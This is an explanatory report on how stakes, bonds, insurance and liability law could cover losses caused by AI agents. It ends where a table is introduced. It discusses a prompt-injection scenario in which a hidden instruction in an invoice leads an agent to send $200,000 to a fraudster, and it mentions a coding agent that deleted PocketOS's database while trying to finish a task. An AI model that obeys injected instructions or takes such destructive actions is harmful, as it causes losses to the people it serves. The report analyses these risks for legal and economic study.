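In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) considered how a government could stop its enforcers from taking bribes. One of their answers was to pay enforcers well, so that they would not want to risk their jobs, and to recoup the extra pay through a bond or entrance fee.

The same logic applies to the clerk. Let g be what she gains from a theft and p the chance that the company catches her. If it does, she loses her stake, B, the value of keeping her job, V, and whatever other penalties cost her, S. If she keeps the stolen money either way, honesty pays when

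p(B + V + S) ≥ g

Suppose she could steal $50,000, the company would catch her a quarter of the time, and V and S together are worth $150,000. Then B + $150,000 must be at least $200,000, so she needs a stake of at least $50,000. The required stake depends heavily on the chance of catching her.

| Chance of catching the thief | Smallest stake that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 50% | None |
| 25% | $50,000 |
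| 10% | $350,000 |
| 5% | $850,000 |

If the clerk had to return the $50,000 whenever the company caught her, she would gain only when she got away with it. The right-hand side of the condition would become (1 − p)g, or $37,500, and no stake would be needed to deter her. An insurer that reliably recovered money from thieves could therefore provide much of the deterrence that a stake does, but the surety company in Lunt's figures recovered less than a quarter of what it had paid out.

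### Why employers seldom ask for stakes

This arithmetic suggests that a company could save money on supervision by demanding a large stake. In the simple model in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989), the most profitable policy is to spend nothing extra on monitoring and set the bond high enough to deter misconduct. In practice, employers spent money on monitoring and rarely required up-front bonds. Bank of America, for example, used 20 people and about $1 million a year to monitor the 3,500 employees of its credit card division.

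Workers may not have the money for a full bond, but employers could still take what they do have as a smaller one. A more serious objection is that an employer could falsely accuse a worker and keep the bond. Sending forfeited bonds to a charity does not solve this, because the employer could still use the threat of forfeiture to make the worker accept lower pay. But Dickens and colleagues doubt that this fear explains most of the pattern. If it did, they would expect large firms with reputations to protect to demand bigger bonds and pay less, but large firms pay more.

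They find two other explanations more convincing. The first is that American and English courts do not enforce contract terms they consider penalties, meaning sums well above the actual loss. At a 10% chance of detection, the clerk would need a stake of $350,000 to deter a $50,000 theft, and a court might well refuse to let the company keep it all. The second is that large stakes offend people. Honest workers may take the demand as a sign of distrust and work less willingly, and managers may be reluctant to impose a punishment that seems out of proportion.

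An AI agent has no morale to damage, which removes one of the main objections to stakes. If a company posts the money on the agent's behalf, a customer could still falsely claim that the agent had failed, and a court could still refuse to enforce a penalty.

### Applying the condition to an AI agent

The wholesaler's agent gained nothing when it sent $200,000 to a stranger, so g has no obvious value for it. The chance of detection, p, may be high because a company can log everything an agent does. But p is multiplied by B + V + S, so even a high chance of detection won't deter an agent that loses nothing when caught.

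Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that today's agents cannot own assets, and that nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine them. A developer could give an agent control of a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it after a bad payment, but this would deter the agent only if its behaviour depended on the balance. If the developer tells the agent that a wrong payment will cost it $50,000 and the agent becomes more careful, the warning caused the change, and would have done so even if the wallet were empty. Training the agent to protect its own money might make the stake a deterrent, but it would also give the agent a motive to steal.

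V and S are no easier to apply. An agent can't be prosecuted, and although a deployer can switch it off, the agent won't necessarily act to avoid this. An agent that did would be alarming for other reasons.

Prompt injection is a problem even for an agent that responds to a stake. If the agent mistakes a fraudster's instruction for the wholesaler's, it will make the payment as if its stake were safe. The fraudster, who posted no stake, keeps the money. A human clerk can also be deceived into losing a stake, although the risk might at least make her check unusual requests.

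#### Reputation as a stake

Xu suggests that agents without assets could stake their reputations instead. Each completed job would raise a public score, and bad work would lower it. This would deter misconduct only if reputation is valuable and slow to replace. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a service that can either behave honestly and keep attracting customers, or take the money entrusted to it and start again with a damaged or new identity.

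Suppose an agent service earns $10,000 a month, and its operator could steal $50,000 with a 25% chance of detection. If detection would cost the operator a year's income while the service rebuilt its reputation, V would be $120,000, and deterring the theft without other penalties would require a stake of $80,000. If the operator could win back its customers under a new name within a month, V would fall to $10,000 and the required stake would rise to $190,000. A good reputation also brings in more business, which gives the operator more of other people's money to steal, so g can rise along with V.

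New identities may be easy for agents to get. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a system launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 that gives agents public identities and records feedback about them. Most registered identities never became active agents, and 53% of those on Ethereum had no link to further information. An active market could still develop, but a registered identity isn't evidence that anyone has much to lose.

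### Stakes from developers and deployers

A stake can influence the company that chooses an agent's safeguards. That company may be tempted to save money on safety, though it is usually not tempted to steal. Suppose the developer of the wholesaler's agent could add a check that costs $20,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $200,000 loss from 20% to 5%. The check would prevent an average of $30,000 in losses a year, which is more than it costs. But if the developer's contract leaves all losses with the wholesaler, the developer saves $20,000 a year by leaving the check out. If the developer had to forfeit a $200,000 stake when the loss occurred, the check would save the developer an average of $30,000 a year.

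The wholesaler gains nothing by posting a stake to itself, because it already bears the loss of its own money. A deployer's stake is more useful when the agent handles customers' money. In either case, something like a deductible would help keep whoever receives the stake careful.

The developer may not have $200,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why this weakens the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability as if it cost $30,000, because they cannot pay more. If the developer is a start-up with $50,000, the check reduces its expected payments by only $7,500 a year, so it will not spend $20,000 on the check. It would need at least $133,333 at risk to justify that expense. Posting its $50,000 as a stake would not make the start-up wealthier, but it would stop the owners from withdrawing the money before a claim.

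Shavell found that a negligence rule, under which careful parties owe nothing, gives poorer companies a stronger incentive to take care. In this example, the developer would forfeit its assets only if it had left out the check. Buying the check would cut its chance of paying from 20% to zero, rather than to 5%, so having $100,000 at risk would be enough to induce it to buy the check. But someone has to decide what counts as proper care.

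A surety could post the $200,000 for the start-up. If it charged only the expected loss, its fee would be $40,000 a year without the check and $10,000 with it, so the start-up would save $30,000 by spending $20,000 on the check. This works only if the surety can tell whether the start-up is using the check. Shavell's model gives the same result for compulsory liability insurance. If insurers can observe how careful their customers are, the customers take the right amount of care, but if insurers cannot, fully insured customers take none. The surety's right to recover its losses from the start-up is worth little, because the start-up has only $50,000.

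Another remedy is to ban companies below a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that this excludes some companies that should be allowed to operate. For example, a chemical plant might have expected accident losses of $100,000 but a worst case of several million. Its owner might be able to pay the $100,000 but not meet a $2 million asset requirement. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, repeated the warning about excluding parties with few assets, which for AI agents would often mean small developers.

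### The Agentic Risk Standard

The most detailed attempt to combine these devices for AI agents is the Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, proposed in April. Two of them work at t54.ai, the company that hosts the standard's code. The standard is a set of rules for holding and releasing money when a customer hires a provider's agent. It works as follows:

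1. The customer and the provider sign an agreement that states the task, the fee, the deadlines and what counts as success.
2. The customer puts the fee in escrow, an account that neither side can empty alone.
3. If the customer must also hand over money for the agent to use, the provider can ask an underwriter to cover it. The underwriter refuses, or quotes a premium and says how much collateral the provider must lock up.
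4. The customer decides whether to pay the premium, and the provider decides whether to post the collateral. If there is no cover, the job goes ahead only if a human customer expressly accepts the risk.
5. Once the required parties have approved, the system releases the customer's money. The agent does the job, and the provider submits evidence such as a bank receipt.
6. An evaluator compares the evidence with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the provider receives the fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed, the customer gets the fee back and can claim for a covered loss, up to the policy's limit. The provider may forfeit its collateral.

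In one example, a customer wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is 20 cents and the provider's collateral is $1. If the $10 disappeared and the policy covered all of it, the collateral would pay $1 and the underwriter would lose $9, less the premium.

The evaluator has a great deal of power, and the standard lets the parties choose one. A bank receipt can prove that an exchange took place, but it would be less useful for deciding whether the wholesaler's agent should have paid for valves that arrived damaged. The provider wants its fee and the underwriter wants to avoid a claim, so both benefit if the evaluator passes a failed job. The customer would want an evaluator that neither of them pays. An AI evaluator could share blind spots with the agent it checks, as could a second model approving payments. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple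 Economics of AGI* that shared blind spots can create false confidence.

#### What the simulation tested

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. The amounts and failure rates were invented. For a job involving M dollars with an estimated failure probability q, the underwriter set the collateral D and the premium as follows:

D = M / (1 + e^(−s(q − m)))

Premium = q(M − D)(1 + λ)

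Here m is the failure probability at which the underwriter asks for collateral equal to half of M, s controls how sharply the collateral requirement rises around that point, and λ is the underwriter's margin. Providers were less likely to post larger amounts. The table applies these rules to a $1,000 job, with m = 20%, s = 10 and no margin.

| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral | Premium | Chance that the provider posts the collateral |
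|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $142 | $17 | 79% |
| 15% | $378 | $93 | 60% |
| 40% | $881 | $48 | 20% |

The premium was lower for the riskiest job than for the middle one because the provider's collateral covered most of the loss. But the provider usually refused to post that much collateral. When a provider refused, the customer cancelled half the time and otherwise went ahead without cover.

With perfect risk estimates and no margin, customers chose cover for 45% of jobs, and their average loss was 61% lower than without underwriting. When the underwriter doubled the premium, customers chose cover for only 13% of jobs, and the reduction in average loss shrank to 24%. The loss figures leave out the premiums customers paid, so they overstate the benefit.

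With no margin, the underwriter charged premiums equal to its expected losses and ended with a deficit of $1,412. That deficit was at least partly bad luck, but a real underwriter could not survive for long without a margin. With a 10% margin, it ended with $3,419. Misjudging risk had a much larger effect. When the underwriter failed to recognise any of the risk, its cover looked cheap, customers chose it for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended with a deficit of $67,483.

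Underwriting lowered the failure rate by 12% to 23%, depending on the underwriter's margin. Hua and colleagues credit the collateral with deterring risky transactions, which it did only by stopping some jobs from going ahead. The simulation fixed each provider's chance of failure in advance, so posting collateral could not make a provider more careful. The results concern screening and depend on the assumed rates at which providers refuse. They provide no evidence on whether a stake would persuade a developer to buy a $20,000 check.

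### Bonds and stakes on a blockchain

Several other proposals hold the money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out when set conditions are met. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system, Recourse, in which the agent's operator or a surety posts the bond. Before the agent acts, a contract specifies what the agent may touch, how to repair damage, what evidence to collect and how to calculate compensation. If the agent deletes too many database records, for example, the system first tries to restore them from a copy. The bond then pays for the remaining loss, up to a cap.

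Recourse pays automatically only if signed records establish what happened and nobody challenges the claim in time. Covered claims with incomplete or disputed evidence go to arbitration. In tests with a database, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by about 50% compared with permission checks and repairs alone. An ordinary escrow account run by one company covered exactly the same losses when it followed the same payout rule. With a blockchain, though, an operator can't refuse to release the money. That matters if the customer doesn't trust the operator or any third party to hold it, but the wholesaler could probably use a bank.

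Recourse excludes data theft and irreversible transfers, since nobody can reliably repair them or limit the damage in advance. The wholesaler's $200,000 payment to a stranger would not qualify. The deletion of PocketOS's database would be closer to what Recourse is designed for only if the company had kept a separate copy and agreed a cap on its lost business beforehand.

False claims are a problem here too. Anyone can challenge a claim by posting money, which they lose if they are wrong. If the claimant and the challenger each post $1,000 and investigating costs $100, the challenger can expect to profit when the claim has more than a 55% chance of being false. If each posts only $100, the challenger cannot profit even if the claim is certainly false. Outsiders would therefore have little reason to check small claims, and the operator would have to look for false ones itself.

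Proposals for simpler staking schemes give less detail on how to prove misconduct. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) describes a market in which agents that verify assets must post a deposit in the system's own digital tokens and lose part of it if they act maliciously or fail in their duties. These tokens could lose much of their value in a scandal, just when victims needed the money. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests deposits of computing time instead, but leaves the detailed design to later work. *AgentCity* (2026) sets aside part of each task's budget for a shared insurance pool, which could help cover losses larger than one agent's stake.

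### Locked capital and losses above the stake

A developer that locks up $200,000 as a stake gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere. If that is 8%, the stake costs $16,000 a year, which is more than the $10,000 expected loss that remains after the developer adds the check. In Gatta and colleagues' model, too, a larger stake reduces the temptation to cheat but makes honest business more expensive.

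A surety can back bonds with less capital than developers would need to stake individually. If 100 developers each stake $200,000, they lock up $20 million. If each has a 5% chance of losing its stake in a given year, the expected losses are five stakes, or $1 million. If the losses were independent, a surety with $3 million could back all 100 developers and would almost never run out of money. But if many of the agents used the same model, one successful attack could cause many losses at once and bankrupt the surety.

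One developer can create a similar problem by using a single stake to reassure many customers. If a fraudster took $200,000 from each of its 50 customers, a shared stake of $200,000 would give each customer $4,000. Recourse prevents this by requiring the bond to cover the maximum payout on every open contract, here $10 million. At 8% a year, that would cost $800,000 annually, or $16,000 per customer, and many customers would probably rather accept the risk than pay.

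But a stake does not have to cover the whole loss to change a developer's behaviour. Putting $133,333 at risk was enough to justify the $20,000 check, and would be even if the possible loss were $5 million. A larger loss would justify more expensive safeguards, and those would need a larger stake. A $100,000 safeguard with the same effect would require about $667,000. The wholesaler could ask the developer for a stake large enough to make the safeguards worth buying, then try to insure the rest of the loss separately.

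## Who is legally liable for what an AI agent does

A stake or an insurance policy sets in advance who will pay for a loss. Without either, the victim has to show that someone is legally liable, under rules written mostly for harm caused by people.

### How the law assigns harm done by staff

Suppose the plumbing wholesaler hires a bookkeeping firm to pay its suppliers, and one of the firm's clerks sends $200,000 of the wholesaler's money to a stranger. The clerk may be liable but probably can't pay. American law gives the wholesaler three main ways to claim against the firm.

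Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud) that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer was careful. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that small detours from the job stay within that scope, but a major departure (a "frolic") does not. The firm would therefore be liable if its clerk carelessly believed a fake email. It would have a better defence if she stole the money for herself, because she would not be doing its work.

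The second route is authority, which lets an employee bind the employer to a contract or a payment even if nobody did anything wrong. Actual authority comes from the employer's instructions. Apparent authority comes from what the employer led an outsider to believe, so a clerk who has ordered stationery for years may bind the firm to an order that her manager privately forbade.

The employer may also have been negligent itself, for instance by hiring the clerk without checking her references or by never reviewing her payments.

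| Route | What the worker must have done | What must be true of the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | Committed a tort within the scope of employment | It had the right to control how the worker did the job |
| Authority | Made a contract or payment with actual or apparent authority | It gave that authority, or led the outsider to believe it had |
| Employer's own negligence | Caused harm, usually through a wrong of their own | It took too little care in hiring, training or supervision |

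### Contracts and statements made by software

AI agents raise the fewest problems in contract law. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes Connecticut's version, under which two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by electronic agents, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

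That proviso doesn't settle the harder question of what happens when a program exceeds its instructions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) applies the ordinary rules of authority. "Buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each" gives express authority, while "order my regular groceries" also gives implied authority to choose among brands. Disputes are likely over matters the instructions don't cover. In an example from Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an agent books a flight that meets all the user's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that having enough time to make the connection was an unstated condition.

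Major merchants have begun changing their contract terms so that a purchase by an authorised AI agent counts as the customer's own, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents create new liability questions for insurers*. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) points to a rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act that can release an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct it. The rule does not protect a company whose own agent made the mistake.

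The best-known case about an AI system's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a man travelling to his grandmother's funeral that he could claim a discount afterwards. The tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

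In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. The passage that Low (2024) quotes from the decision shows that the tribunal took this to amount to a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) describes that claim as the airline's own argument in court. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so *Moffatt* did not hold an employer liable for a digital employee's tort. The law firm Lerners lists the elements the tribunal applied: Air Canada owed a duty of care, made an untrue statement, did so negligently, and caused a loss to a customer who relied on it. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is a sensible warning to companies that hope to blame their software.

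In May 2026, a Munich court went further and held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The overviews had described a publisher as running subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, explains that German law normally holds a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The court did not apply that rule because the overview made new claims that the linked pages did not contain. It also rejected the argument that users should have checked the answer. Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what that system produces. An interim injunction about search results is limited support for such a broad conclusion, though courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and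 Hamm have reasoned in a similar direction, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may hear an appeal from Hamm.

### Treating the deployer as an employer

An agent that moves money differs from one that makes a statement, because the company using it may not have said anything to the victim. The argument for holding the deployer vicariously liable is that a firm should not owe its clients less because it replaced a clerk with software. The firm chose the task, set the limits and kept the savings. Schneier on Security argues on these grounds that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them.

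The main legal obstacle is that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort. As of 2024, Weil and colleagues knew of no court that had held software liable for a tort. They also cite the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, which calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Some scholars reply that its drafters had much simpler programs in mind.

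In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also treated an AI agent as a tool. Amazon had sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, over a browser assistant that can shop on websites. The court said the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, and it lifted a preliminary order against the company.

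The ruling depended on how the product worked. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the user's own browser exchanged data with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only analysed screenshots and sent back directions. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacts other companies from its developer's servers. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users, who might now be the ones exposed to Amazon's claims.

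Treating an AI agent as a tool makes the firm using it responsible for the contracts it enters, but can limit the firm's liability in tort. If the bookkeeping firm's AI agent orders stationery, the firm is bound as if it had placed the order itself. If the AI agent sends a client's money to a stranger, the firm can argue that it is liable only if it was careless in choosing or using the AI agent. If a human clerk carelessly made the same payment, the firm would be liable even if it had done nothing wrong itself.

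Ayres and Balkin try to close this gap. They accept that AI agents lack intentions in the human sense and propose that the law judge them by objective standards. A court could presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or could compare its conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. For the $200,000 payment, a court would ask whether a reasonable payments clerk would have sent that sum to a new account without calling the supplier, and would not have to decide what the model believed. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's actual states of mind mainly to protect their liberty, and that this reason doesn't apply to programs because they have no liberty.

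This resembles the substantial-certainty test that some courts use for fidelity bonds, but Ayres and Balkin are writing about liability to victims. A court deciding an insurance claim would still have to apply the policy's wording.

Their proposal is less clear about whose conduct the court should judge. In one passage they insist that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human. But when they discuss a language model that invents crimes about someone, they reject the comparison with a careless journalist and ask whether the designers took reasonable care. Under the second approach, a careful bookkeeping firm could avoid paying for an error that it would have been liable for if a clerk had made it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with AI actions that would be illegal if a human performed them. A court could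 use that comparison to supply the missing tort, making the firm owe whatever it would have owed if a clerk had done the same thing.

Comparing an agent with a clerk can still be awkward. A clerk would never obey invisible text in an invoice, so an agent that does would almost always fail the test, which would make the firm liable nearly automatically. That might be fair, but it is close to strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

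Two further conditions of vicarious liability are uncertain. The first is control. Weil and colleagues doubt that the doctrine suits agents whose owners cannot supervise them in practice. But Chang points out in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) that the *Restatement* requires only a right to control, even if the principal rarely uses it. A deployer can rewrite an agent's instructions, override its decisions or switch it off.

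The other uncertain condition is that the agent must have acted within the scope of employment. Weil and colleagues expect an agent's conduct to remain within that scope if it pursues the deployer's goal by means the deployer would reject. This would probably cover PocketOS's coding agent, which deleted the company's database while trying to finish an assigned task. If an agent pursued a goal of its own, however, the deployer would probably escape liability, which is odd because the victim would lose the claim just when the agent had behaved most dangerously.

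Weil and colleagues therefore think vicarious liability for AI agents is possible but not the default. That still seems right two years later. The Ninth Circuit said in August that there was little or no case law on responsibility for these agents.

### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor as an agent

*Mobley v. Workday* has gone further than any other American case in applying agency law to an AI product, but the "agent" is the company that sells the software. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform, and every employer rejected him. He sued Workday but none of the employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. Federal employment law defines an employer to include "any agent" of one,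 and the judge thought Workday could qualify as an agent because its software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than mechanically applying the employers' criteria.

A ruling on June 22, 2026 strengthened the case under California law. The judge held that a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in a regulated activity, rejecting Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

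Nobody has yet proved that Workday's hiring software discriminated. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from November 10. In them, Workday asked the judge to reject nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them, and calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

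Employers also remain exposed to liability. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since October bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

Chang would distinguish vendors that take a substantial part in a decision from those that merely supply a tool. The vendor of an agent that chooses which invoices to pay would be in the first group, and the vendor of a database that stores invoices would be in the second. But the wholesaler could not simply borrow Mobley's theory, because it relies on statutes that make an employer's agents liable for discrimination, and no equivalent statute covers a payment to the wrong account.

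### Negligence by the deployer or developer

A victim can bring a negligence claim without settling whether software can be an agent. They must show that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. This gives companies a reason to adopt sensible controls. A well-known formula from a 1947 American case treats a company as negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Under this formula, a company would be negligent if it omitted a $20,000 precaution that would prevent an average of $30,000 in losses a year.

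It is hard to prove that a reasonable precaution would have prevented the loss. Weil and colleagues point out that nobody has fully solved the problem of making AI systems reliable, so the victim may struggle to identify what the developer should have done. They also doubt that courts will treat the decision to use an agent as negligent in itself. A victim could easily argue that a bookkeeping firm with no payment limits was negligent, but a firm that followed industry practice and still lost the money might owe nothing.

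A developer might also argue that it could not have foreseen the particular way its agent failed. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, another paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that courts should not excuse a developer merely because the chain of events was new or obscure. The paper concerns personal injury, but its reasoning applies well to prompt injection, which is a well-known danger even when a fraudster's exact words are new.

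Purely financial losses create another problem, because American courts often refuse to let strangers recover them in negligence. The bookkeeping firm's client can rely on its contract with the firm, but it usually has no contract with the developer.

### Product liability and the new European rules

Product liability puts the cost of a defect on the company that made the product. One argument for applying it to AI agents is that a developer can fix a flaw once for all its customers, while a bookkeeping firm that uses the agent cannot retrain the model. Another is that the victim does not have to find out which of the developer's employees made a mistake.

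In the United States, product liability is a weaker basis for suing an AI agent's developer than it sounds. Weil and colleagues note that it applies to commercial sellers of products, so a developer that provides its agent as a service may avoid it. Courts also judge claims about defective design and inadequate warnings by standards of reasonableness, so plaintiffs still face much of the difficulty of proving negligence.

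The European Union has removed the first of these obstacles with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, including AI software that customers use online. Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* notes that the directive also eases the claimant's burden of proof. For example, a court can presume a defect if the developer fails to produce relevant evidence that the court ordered. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so older products remain under the previous law.

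The wholesaler still could not claim compensation under the directive. Only natural persons can, and only for injury, damage to property or the loss of data. The directive excludes purely financial loss and property used exclusively for professional purposes. A company therefore could not use it to recover money its agent paid to a fraudster, though a consumer might have a claim if their agent destroyed family photographs.

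The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped more. It would have let courts hearing fault-based claims order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business that loses money through someone else's agent must therefore rely on its contracts and on national law.

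### Strict liability for some harms

If reasonable care cannot make AI agents safe, negligence law leaves the remaining losses with the victims. Strict liability would move those losses to the companies that profit from the agents. The law already imposes strict liability for activities such as blasting with dynamite.

Courts are unlikely to extend that rule to a payment agent. The current American version covers only uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and a $200,000 transfer physically harms nobody. Weil and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that deploying AI agents was clearly not yet common, but that would be much harder to argue today. They would prefer legislators to impose strict liability for a subset of AI harms, with compulsory insurance for some uses and larger punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophic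 risks.

Strict liability could also discourage companies from using an agent that is safer than a person. Suppose a clerk causes clients an average of $10,000 in losses a year, and the firm must pay the $6,000 for which the clerk is at fault. An AI agent would cause only $8,000 in losses, but under strict liability the firm would have to pay all of it. If the two cost the same to run, the firm would save $2,000 a year by keeping the clerk, even though the clerk causes $2,000 more in losses. A legislator could avoid this by applying the same liability rule to clerks and agents, or by limiting strict liability to harms that human staff do not cause, such as those that occur when an agent follows hidden instructions.

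### Legal personality and a compensation fund

A more radical idea is to make the agent a legal person that victims can sue. A victim would then always have a defendant, even if the attacker had vanished and neither the developer nor the deployer had been careless. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, along with compensation funds. By 2020 the Parliament no longer saw a need for legal personality.

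Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that legal personhood for AI agents is neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace, whereas an AI agent can act without one. Making an agent a legal person could also let a developer put its riskiest work into an "electronic person" with only $1,000 in assets.

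Gervais and Nay (2026) likewise argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can attribute an agent's conduct to the people and companies behind it without granting it personhood. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary, they treat legal personhood and responsibility for conduct as separate questions.

A compensation fund doesn't depend on legal personality either. If 100,000 deployers each contributed $100 a year, the fund could repay fifty $200,000 losses a year. But careful deployers would pay as much as careless ones unless the fund varied its charges or recovered money from those at fault.

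### One payment from a client's account

Now suppose the bookkeeping firm replaces its clerk with an AI agent that has access to the wholesaler's bank account. A fraudster sends an invoice with a hidden instruction, and the agent transfers $200,000 to the fraudster's account. The fraudster's bank freezes $40,000, which the wholesaler gets back, but the other $160,000 is lost. The wholesaler pays the firm $60,000 a year, and the firm pays the developer $24,000 a year for the agent.

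Everyone except the fraudster has a plausible excuse. FBT Gibbons' *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong* describes the same pattern in shopping. The payment company can say that the order came through a valid channel, the platform can say that the agent followed its settings, and the customer can say that nobody authorised the result.

**The fraudster** owes the full amount, but a claim is useful only if someone can find the fraudster or the money. The fraudster's bank is usually safe from a claim because American law generally lets it rely on the account number in a payment order, even if the name doesn't match, unless it knows about the mismatch.

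**The wholesaler's bank** can rely on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs business transfers and has been adopted in nearly the same form by every state. *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate, 2025) reproduces the main provision, which treats an order as the customer's if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under agency law. The wholesaler would say it authorised payments to suppliers, not to thieves. The bank might reply that the firm had apparent authority, because the wholesaler had let it make thousands of payments with the same credentials.

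The bank may not need that argument. If the bank and the wholesaler had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the order is effective "whether or not authorized". The agent used valid credentials, so its order would probably pass the procedure. An exception applies if the customer proves that the order was not caused, even indirectly, by anyone it had entrusted with payments or anyone who had gained access to its payment facilities. The wholesaler had entrusted payments to the bookkeeping firm. If the wholesaler blamed the fraudster instead, the bank could answer that the fraudster had gained access through the agent.

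The wholesaler would have a much better claim if it had instructed its bank in writing to reject transfers above $10,000 to new accounts. The bank must also comply with such restrictions to hold the customer to an unauthorised order. A spending cap at the bank can therefore limit the size of a loss and change who bears it, but a cap only in the agent's own instructions would not affect the bank's liability.

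Consumers face similar rules. Goodwin explains that if a consumer gives an agent the credentials to make electronic transfers, the law presumes the transfers are authorised, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer wanted. Consumers have more room to dispute a credit card payment when goods do not arrive as agreed, though the merchant usually bears that loss. The lawyer David Tilbury told Out-Law that Britain had no guidance on who is liable when an AI agent is involved in a payment.

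The wholesaler's most promising claim is against **the bookkeeping firm**, because the two have a contract. If the firm promised to pay only suppliers on an agreed list, it broke that promise whether or not it was careless. If it promised only to use reasonable care, the wholesaler must show what the firm did wrong, such as letting an agent that reads strangers' invoices also choose who gets paid. The contract may cap the firm's liability, though some courts will not enforce a cap against a claim of gross negligence.

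**The developer** has probably capped its liability too. According to an insurance industry report cited in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026), standard vendor contracts limit damages to twelve months of fees, which here would be $24,000. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. The firm could ask for an indemnity, a promise by the developer to cover the firm's liability to clients for payments caused by prompt injection. But if the indemnity falls under the same cap, the developer would still owe no more than $24,000.

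The cap in the developer's contract limits what its customer can recover, but the wholesaler never agreed to that cap and could sue the developer directly for the full $160,000. Courts are usually reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, however, so the wholesaler might recover nothing.

The table shows who would bear the $160,000 in four situations. The first two assume that the developer broke its contract with the firm and pays up to its cap.

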